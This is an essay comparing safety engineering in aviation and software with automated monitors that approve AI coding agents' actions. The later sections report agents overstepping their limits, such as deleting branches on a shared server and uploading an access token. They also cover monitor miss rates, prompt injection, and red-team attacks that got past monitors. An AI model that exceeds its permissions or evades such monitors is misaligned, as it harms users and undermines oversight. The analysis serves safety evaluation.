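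Individual accidents provide strong evidence for better displays, but experiments provide less. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from a breakdown, although it had too few studies to rule out a benefit. Displays also help only if operators look at them, and Bainbridge pointed out that operators will not watch a screen of target values if the computer almost never fails. She added that a computer able to calculate those values could raise the alarm itself.

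### Hiding test cases among the real ones

If watchers lose attention because nothing happens, one remedy is to give them test events to catch. Airport X-ray software adds the image of a weapon to a picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it.

Bainbridge warned against making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study that Bainbridge described, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Parasuraman and colleagues kept people more alert by varying how much the automatic routine missed, but no plant would want real failures just to keep its operators alert. Hidden test cases avoid this problem if the software withdraws each one before it leads to any real action.

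Test cases also let managers measure how often an operator misses faults. Suppose an operator catches 45 of 60 test cases. The estimated miss rate is 25 per cent, and the true rate for faults like these is probably between 16 and 37 per cent. Without the tests, a manager might wait years for enough real faults to make any estimate.

The estimate applies only to faults that resemble the tests. If the tests look different from real faults, operators may learn to recognise them, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests, and do well on them without getting better at spotting real faults. Tests also take attention away from real work. The evidence for this remedy in control rooms and cockpits is mostly indirect. The remedy also doesn't help operators take over, because an operator can spot a fault promptly and still not know how to fix it.

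### Designs that don't depend on a sudden takeover

Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a process can go wrong. If shutting down is cheap and simple, it should be automatic. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can take over by hand. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. In between, operators can use well-rehearsed actions to gain time.

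An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, but pilots or computers can often keep it steady while the crew diagnoses a fault. On Air France 447, the left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed within about a minute. If the pilots or the computers had held the wings level and kept the nose angle and thrust close to their cruise settings for that minute, the aircraft would probably have stayed near its normal speed. Instead, the computers handed control to the pilots in turbulence as soon as they detected that their data was unreliable. The 737 MAX design similarly relied on pilots to diagnose a moving tailplane within seconds.

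Earlier warning also helps. In tests of automated cars, drivers who had seven seconds' notice used some of the extra time to decide what to do, which helped them avoid braking suddenly. But the machine can give early warning only if it can detect that it is about to reach its limits, and it could not do so when ice was building up inside a probe.

Another approach is to leave people with part of the decision throughout, so they never have to start from nothing. The navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris supports this, and the 2014 meta-analysis recommends it where takeover matters most. But the meta-analysis also found no level of automation that gave the benefits of automation without making takeover somewhat worse. Keeping people involved also sacrifices some of the routine performance that automation was meant to provide, and in a complex cockpit that loss can be serious. Bainbridge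 cites simulator work in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot once they had the rest of the cockpit to manage.

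## What evidence was required before human control was removed

Bainbridge advised that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Before people give up control, someone has to decide how reliable that response must be and what evidence would be enough to show it. Aviation regulators have answered both questions in unusual detail, and their requirements for engine controls are very different from those for flight controls.

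### How safe an electronic engine control has to be

A hydromechanical control meters fuel to a jet engine with springs, cams and a flyweight governor much like Watt's. In older cockpits, the pilot or flight engineer watched the temperature and speed gauges and eased the thrust lever back before the engine passed its limits. With full-authority electronic control, the pilot uses the lever only to select the desired thrust, and a computer works out the fuel flow and keeps the engine within its limits.

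The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft engines in the United States. The FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) says an electronic system should be at least as safe and reliable as the hydromechanical one it replaces. This standard is convenient because the old system has a service record to compare against. For turbine engines, this means the electronics should cause no more than one loss of thrust control per 100,000 engine flight hours. Loss of control includes being unable to adjust the thrust between idle and 90 per cent of maximum. It also includes the control system making the thrust swing so badly that the crew shuts the engine down.

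The FAA left the number out of the regulation itself because it considered such figures too specific for a rule, according to *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Control System Requirements* (2008). Manufacturers can propose a different rate if they can justify it.

One loss per 100,000 hours may sound lax, but an airliner has at least two engines. If the engines fail independently, the chance that both lose thrust control in the same hour is

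(1/100,000) × (1/100,000) = 1 in 10 billion

The regulation also requires that, if everything is working at the start, no single electrical or electronic fault should cause a loss of thrust control. Most manufacturers use two computer channels so that one can take over from the other, but this works only if the fault is detected. In *Full-Authority Fault-Tolerant Electronic Engine Control Systems for Variable Cycle Engines*, a study for the US Air Force, McGlone, Davies and colleagues (1981) concluded that redundancy was necessary but that software checks would be complex and costly and would never catch every fault.

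The FAA acknowledges in its guidance that true single-fault tolerance might require three channels or perfect fault detection, but it accepts two-channel systems as "essentially" tolerant because they have performed very well in service. EASA's *AMC 20-3B Certification of Engines Equipped with Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2020) has the same limit for turbine engines and makes the same allowance. The FAA is more cautious about a fault that leaves an engine at high thrust and unresponsive to the lever. Such a fault can be catastrophic at some points in a flight, so the aircraft maker needs a modified engine control or a separate system to protect against it.

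### Two channels with the same program

The one-in-10-billion figure holds only if failures are independent. Connectors and chips wear out at different times, but two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same moment. The FAA gives identical software in a multi-engine, dual-channel system as an example of a single common-mode fault (its term for a common-cause failure), and asks manufacturers to take extra care in design, testing or maintenance. It also says that wrong assumptions about independence are among the main reasons safety analyses reach invalid conclusions. Missing data can cause the same kind of failure as a bug. In 2015, an Airbus A400M crashed near Seville after three of its four engines lost the same calibration data.

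Yet the FAA has allowed every channel to run the same software if the manufacturer develops it to the strictest level of an industry standard. Whether this is a reasonable substitute for different software depends on how much protection different software would give and on what meeting the standard can establish.

### Where one in a billion comes from

For aircraft systems, including flight controls, the strictest target applies to catastrophic failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, 10,000 times stricter than the engine limit.

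The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the one-in-a-billion limit to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the new aircraft to do better, so they required its catastrophic system failures to total less than one per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to add up the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

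The FAA acknowledges that these were guesses, but it has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### The rule of three

Suppose that failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−rT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, the system has to run without failure for so long that a system with rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of managing it:

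e^(−rT) = 0.05

T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

This is the "rule of three". The table applies it to the two targets and to two others from the FAA's guidance.

| Target | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 systems running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours (failure of an engine's overspeed protection) | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (loss of thrust control) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
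| 1 in 10 million hours ("hazardous" failure) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours ("catastrophic" failure) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A fleet of 500 twin-engined airliners, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates about 300,000 engine hours in a month. Regulators can therefore find out fairly soon after an engine enters service whether its controls meet the limit. If one failure occurs, the required hours rise to about 4.7/r, which is still practical.

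Testing cannot show that a system meets the stricter target. The Airbus A330 and A340 had flown about 28 million hours by the time of the Qantas 72 investigation. Even if a particular failure had never occurred in those hours, they would have shown only that its rate was below about one per 9 million hours. The rule also assumes that the test resembles real service and that the software stays the same, so strictly, each update starts the count again.

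### Why Butler and Finelli ruled out testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the software just met that target, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

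Engineers might instead extrapolate. Failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, and a curve fitted to this trend predicts the failure rate after the next fix. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs near the start and on 0.08 per cent after programmers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23 bugs in total, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

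Testing faster than real time helps when a system acts rarely. A program that handles one input a month could meet the target after 16 days of tests at ten inputs per second. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second in normal use and usually needs most of the computer's capacity to do so, which leaves little room to speed up its tests.

The most attractive option is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote, each gives a wrong answer once in a million inputs, and they fail independently. The vote goes wrong when at least two are wrong together, which has a probability of about

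3p² = 3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

per input. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours, from programs that engineers could test in weeks. Without independence the calculation is meaningless, and by Butler and Finelli's reckoning the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

Testing whether versions fail independently raises the original problem again. Experiments can show that programs fail together, but they cannot rule this out for very reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and a manufacturer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

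The argument concerns what engineers can know. A program that nobody can test to one in a billion may still be that reliable, or even perfect. But the argument against statistical testing is hard to fault, and the statistician Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't depend on statistics, but the specification can still be wrong.

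### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson had already tested N-version programming, which uses voting among separately written programs, in 1986. Their well-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, checked whether such programs fail independently. The idea dates from 1978, and N versions cost around N times as much as one, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software research blog Shape of Code.

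Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them, and six versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with at most about 170 if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level and advised using multiple versions "with care".

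The likeliest explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Several of the students, working separately, had mishandled the same awkward geometry. Two NASA researchers, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, had described the effect mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. Two versions then fail together with probability

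average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are difficult, each version fails on 7 per cent of those, and no version fails on anything else. The average failure rate is then 0.07 per cent, as in the experiment. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 2 million inputs. In this example they fail together about once in 20,000, even if no one copied anyone else's work.

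Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at UCLA had developed it, objected that the task was small and that the students had not followed the strict procedures meant to prevent shared mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused their critics of describing the work inaccurately. The critics' objections are a reasonable warning against applying the size of the effect to professional avionics. But they do not show that separately written versions fail independently, which the supporters would have had to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed Knight and Leveson's result.

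Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, later worked on the same project, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which examined 20 versions of an aerospace program. By then researchers had gone from asking whether versions fail independently to asking how much redundancy improves reliability when they don't.

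### When different designs still help

Taking a majority vote among several versions of a program can reduce errors considerably. If three of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had been picked at random, their majority vote would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, based on the counts of how many versions failed on each input. Voting would therefore have cut the error rate by a factor of 19 on average, but the factor would have been nearly 500 if the programs had failed independently. An unlucky choice of three would have done worse, and it is uncertain whether the gain would be as large for programs that were much more reliable to begin with.

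Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. In the extended model, the variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are difficult for one method are also difficult for the other. The covariance is small if the two methods have different weak spots. It can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. A second team therefore reduces joint failures more if it uses a different method, or measures a different quantity, than if it only follows the same specification. For example, a mechanical device that cuts off fuel when a turbine spins too fast shares few weak spots with a computer program.

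Manufacturers have differed on whether separately written programs are worth the cost. Airbus gave the A320 two types of flight control computer, with different processors and separately written software. Boeing had planned separate programs for the 777's main flight computers, but settled on one program, translated by different compilers for three kinds of processor. This guards against faults in the chips and compilers but not against a mistake in the program itself. The money saved can be spent on improving the one program. Nobody can measure the benefit of either approach when the failure probability is as low as one in a billion, so the choice depends on engineering judgement.

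### What regulators accept instead of a test

Instead of exhaustive testing, the FAA relies on development assurance, which means checking how engineers made the software. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published by the industry body RTCA. Its requirements are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences, and turbine engine controls normally need to meet the strictest level, Level A. Engineers have to trace every requirement through to the code and to a test, and someone other than the author has to check much of the work. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the lever is pulled back, this takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled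 back.

Work of this kind catches many coding errors and leaves a record that a regulator can inspect, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, existing methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". The process also can't guarantee that the requirements are right. On the 737 MAX, the MCAS software did what Boeing's flawed requirements specified.

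Fault analysis is meant to find problems that come from the design as a whole. Engineers work upwards from each part, asking what happens if it fails, and downwards from each disaster, asking which combinations of failures could cause it. They can then test the rates of the individual failures when the combined rate is too low to test directly. For example, a turbine that spins too fast may burst, and the FAA wants the chance of an overspeed combined with a failure of the protection against it to be below one in 100 million per hour. Showing that directly would take 300 million failure-free hours. But if control faults cause an overspeed less than once in 10,000 hours, and the protection fails equally rarely, the chance of both in the same hour is below one in 100 million, and each part needs only 30,000 failure-free hours. An electronic protection system also needs a test every time the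 engine starts or stops, since it could otherwise fail unnoticed and stay broken for months.

Multiplying the failure probabilities again assumes that the two parts fail independently. Engineers therefore have to look for anything that could disable both, such as a fire, the failure of a shared power supply or a maintenance error, but they can only look for causes they think of.

The analysis then treats the crew as a safeguard. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If pilots can recognise a warning and the response doesn't overload them, the analysis may assume that they will respond correctly. This looks like the weakest part of the method, given how experienced crews have handled unfamiliar faults. The 2024 guidance does tell manufacturers to confirm that crews will notice the warning and have time to act. It follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise documenting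 pilots' response times.

Service experience provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Engine makers could gather it in stages. They began with electronics that only trimmed a hydromechanical control, then moved to full-authority electronics with a hydromechanical backup, and finally to two electronic channels with no such backup. Until the last stage, the older system limited the harm a failure could do while the new one accumulated hours. The FAA lets manufacturers cite the record of a similar system, but they have to identify the differences and explain why the record still applies. Where a failure could be catastrophic, it expects the two systems to be very similar. This caution is justified because a small change can introduce a new weakness, as the software update behind the 2025 A320 recall did.

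Incident reporting continues to test a system's safety after approval. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults, and regulators can then order repairs or ground a fleet. These reports are much better at disproving a safety claim than at confirming one. If a failure really has a rate of one in a billion hours, the chance of seeing it even once in a fleet's first 30 million hours is about 3 per cent, so a single case is a strong reason to doubt the original analysis. A clean record over the same period would show only that the rate was below one in 10 million hours. Reporting also depends on the fault leaving a trace and on someone recognising it. If a failure has no milder warning signs, the first report may be of a crash.

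## How automated monitors are replacing human approval of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by editing files, running commands or fetching web pages. Anthropic, an AI developer, at first relied on users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to approve the agent's actions one at a time. During 2026 it handed most of that job to an automated monitor, software that judges another system's actions and can block or report them.

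The FAA wanted electronic engine controls to be at least as safe as the mechanical ones they replaced. Anthropic set itself a similar standard. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes months of tests that measured both users and the monitor to find out whether the monitor was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

### What the user was approving

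Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history.) The model proposes a command that lists the branches. The program around the model shows the command to the developer and runs it only if the developer approves. The program then returns the output to the model, which proposes the next command.

Claude Code's original settings required the user to approve every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agent chose every step but could run nothing without the user's approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A developer therefore could not start a long task and walk away.

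Human approval protects the user only if the user reads the commands. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them closely. In March it reported that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and by August they accepted 97 per cent. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's written plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may have rejected some because they preferred another approach.

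By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many users had therefore already given up on approving each action themselves, and without a monitor their agents often ran with no check at all.

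Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal but went further than the user would have allowed.

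### What happens to a command in auto mode

In auto mode, the program first checks whether an action is exempt from the monitor's review. The agent can read and search files without review because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits and undo them with version control. The user's own narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones that would let the most damaging commands skip the monitor.

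Other actions, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and the launch of further agents, go to the monitor before they run. The monitor is itself a language model, and in the March version it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers could also run the agent on the same model, in which case one copy was checking another.

The monitor works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without written reasoning. If it allows the command, the command runs. If it flags the command, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the verdict from this slower review is final.

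Both stages apply more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or skipping a review on a shared system. They then check for exceptions and for the user's consent. In the example, listing the branches is harmless. But if the agent then tries to delete branches from a shared server, the monitor should block the command, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

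Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions, but deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of earlier actions. An explanation might make a bad action sound reasonable. Results can include files and web pages written by strangers, who may have planted instructions to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A separate check scans results when they arrive and warns the agent if they look suspicious.

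In Anthropic's tests, the monitor missed more overeager actions when it received the extra text. Withholding the user's messages as well as this text reduced the misses further, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

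When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program stops. This takeover is easier for the person than the one on Air France 447, because the agent waits while the user works out what has happened. But the fallback counts only blocked actions, so an agent whose dangerous actions all get past the monitor never triggers it.

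### What 52 real cases can show

Anthropic published three tests with the March design. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the monitor blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
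| Fast filter and slower review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review covers only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any the filter missed. It was therefore bound to reduce false alarms, while misses could only stay the same or rise. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the review would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through one more dangerous action.

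Needless blocks matter because after twenty blocks the user has to go back to approving commands by hand. With the filter alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, so auto mode would hardly have allowed long unattended work. Adding the second-stage review would raise the number to about 5,000.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Seventeen per cent of 52 cases is nine misses, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. (The filter's 6.6 per cent is not a whole number of cases, perhaps because Anthropic averaged several runs.) The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The monitor might do better or worse on those.

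In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as destructive but mistakenly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People also find it hard to judge whether a user has agreed to an action, since the answer depends on what the user meant by a short, vague request.

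Anthropic concluded from these figures that auto mode was a large improvement for someone who had switched off the checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read every command.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode still spread quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic released it as a research preview for customers on its Team plan and planned to extend it to business and API customers within days. The company recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little harm.

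On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Large organisations still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic said the default would extend the following week to most of its Claude apps on those three plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

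Safety was only part of the reason for replacing human approval with automated monitors. An agent that does not stop for approval can work for hours, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes for review. Those customers may already have been the heaviest users, so the monitor may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic also sells the work that agents do, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the monitor is safe.

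### How 1,053 people did against the monitor

The main evidence for the August decision was a controlled study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a project set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The researchers later gave the monitor the same commands.

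The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the monitor blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The monitor's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The decline resembles the one in vigilance experiments and supports the idea of approval fatigue, though some of it could have occurred because the testers who completed 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Mackworth's watchers performed far better than that after two hours. Many of the testers may not have read the commands, or may not have understood them.

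### Whether a person and a monitor together do better

Keeping both checks seems natural, so that a command runs only if the monitor and a person both allow it. Anthropic did not test this, but the result can be roughly estimated from its figures. The monitor blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused 6 that the monitor allowed.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
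|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Only the 110 commands that got past both checks would have run, so the two together would have caught

1 − 110/1,053 = 89.6 per cent

If people and the monitor had missed commands independently, together they would have caught

1 − (910/1,053) × (116/1,053) = 90.5 per cent

So people and the monitor together do slightly worse than they would if their misses were independent. People refused 15 per cent of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. With independent misses, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, but they refused 6. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise, as some inputs were harder for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. The gap is probably not due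 to chance, but if the testers all saw the same few commands, one or two unusual ones could account for it.

The testers' low catch rate matters more here than the weakness they share with the monitor. Adding them to the monitor raised its score by 0.6 percentage points, and the gain would have been only 1.5 points if their misses had been completely independent of the monitor's. A reviewer who caught half of the monitor's misses would bring the combined score to 94.5 per cent. But that reviewer would have to read the commands the monitor had approved, which are nearly all of them, and would soon face the same long run of harmless requests.

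### How far to trust the August results

The study has limits. Anthropic designed it and published the results, although an outside company ran the sessions. The testers were working on other people's code, which was unfamiliar to them. A developer whose own database was at risk would have more reason to read a command and would be more likely to notice that it was out of place. But the testers knew someone was assessing their work, which may have made them more careful than usual.

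These problems could easily change the 13.6 per cent figure, but they are unlikely to reverse the result, since people would have needed to catch more than six times as many commands to match the monitor. The study is good evidence that the monitor is better than people who approve commands out of habit. It is weak evidence about how the monitor compares with a careful reviewer checking a few important commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

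A larger omission is that Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the August version. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent in this study. The March rate of 0.4 per cent makes it unlikely that the monitor was blocking indiscriminately, but Anthropic had changed it since then. One customer, Gusto, found that the monitor blocked something in about 10 per cent of its sessions, which does not suggest that false alarms were very common, though the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were justified.

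Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the sessions that were never flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

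Two outside companies tested the monitor against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks on it and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the monitor. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement on the withheld attacks is more convincing because Anthropic could not have adjusted the monitor to fit them.

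Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average without it, so there was almost nothing for the monitor to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review, which is better evidence that automatic review can help. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could change that result.

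### OpenAI's monitoring after the fact

OpenAI uses a monitor to review its own staff's coding-agent sessions after they end and send worrying cases to people. The monitor receives the whole session, including the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from its blocking monitor.

A review after the fact cannot restore a deleted database or undo the leak of a password. But the monitor can assess a whole session, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting anyone's work. Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary, because each may reveal problems that the other misses. For agents inside the company, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both monitoring after the fact and classifiers that block actions. OpenAI hopes to make its monitor fast enough to check actions before they happen, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

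In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's own tests. Apart from tests, no session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as sustained scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as cases they had not reported.

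The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only as far as the monitor would have detected such behaviour, and these figures don't include a miss rate. Matching the employees' reports is a modest achievement, since people report what they happen to notice. The cases that are hardest to detect would be missing from both the monitor's alerts and the employees' reports.

Outsiders have since tested the system more directly. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that three weeks of testing with access to OpenAI's internal code and staff revealed several new weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

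Automated monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents used inside AI companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. They want independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test claims about the monitors' coverage and detection. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has an interest in the idea because it has begun piloting it with OpenAI. Still, the figures that companies publish leave out much of what an outsider would need to check them.

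### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. That classifier does a different job from auto mode's monitor, but the gap shows that a safeguard at a leading developer can fall short for most of a year without anyone realising.

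METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring seem weaker to them than the published evidence did.

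The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. The company's willingness to publish such criticism makes the review more credible. The review's reasoning implies that the low rating may not last, because as models become more capable, more of the protection will have to come from safeguards such as monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

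## Which engineering lessons carry over to AI monitors

As AI agents become more capable, safety will depend more on the monitors that check them. The table compares this kind of monitoring with the four older cases.

| | What the controller measures | How fast it must act | Tested model of the process? | Safe fallback | Can the controlled party adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car engines | Air flow, oxygen in the exhaust | Many times a second | Yes | Fuel calculation without the sensor, plus a warning light | The engine can't, but its maker can |
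| Aircraft | Speed, attitude, angle of attack | Hundredths of a second to minutes | Yes, for the conditions tested | Simpler control laws, with no way to stop in flight | The aircraft can't, but pilots react to the software |
| Power grids | Frequency, voltage, power flows | Milliseconds to minutes | Yes, but weaker for voltage | Disconnecting some customers | Hardly, though plant owners choose their own settings |
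| Markets | Prices, orders | Milliseconds to minutes | No | Stopping trade, at a cost to people who need to sell | Yes |
| AI agents | Proposed actions, the user's request | Before a risky action runs | No | Blocking the action, if the agent can wait | Possibly |

AI agents most resemble markets. Nobody has a tested model of how AI agents or market participants will behave, and both may respond to whatever controls them. But unlike an aircraft or a power grid, most AI agents can wait while somebody checks an action.

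### Harm has no gauge

An AI monitor reads a proposed command and estimates whether the user would object, because no instrument measures harm the way a governor measures speed or an engine computer measures oxygen. The monitor therefore needs information about what the user would allow.

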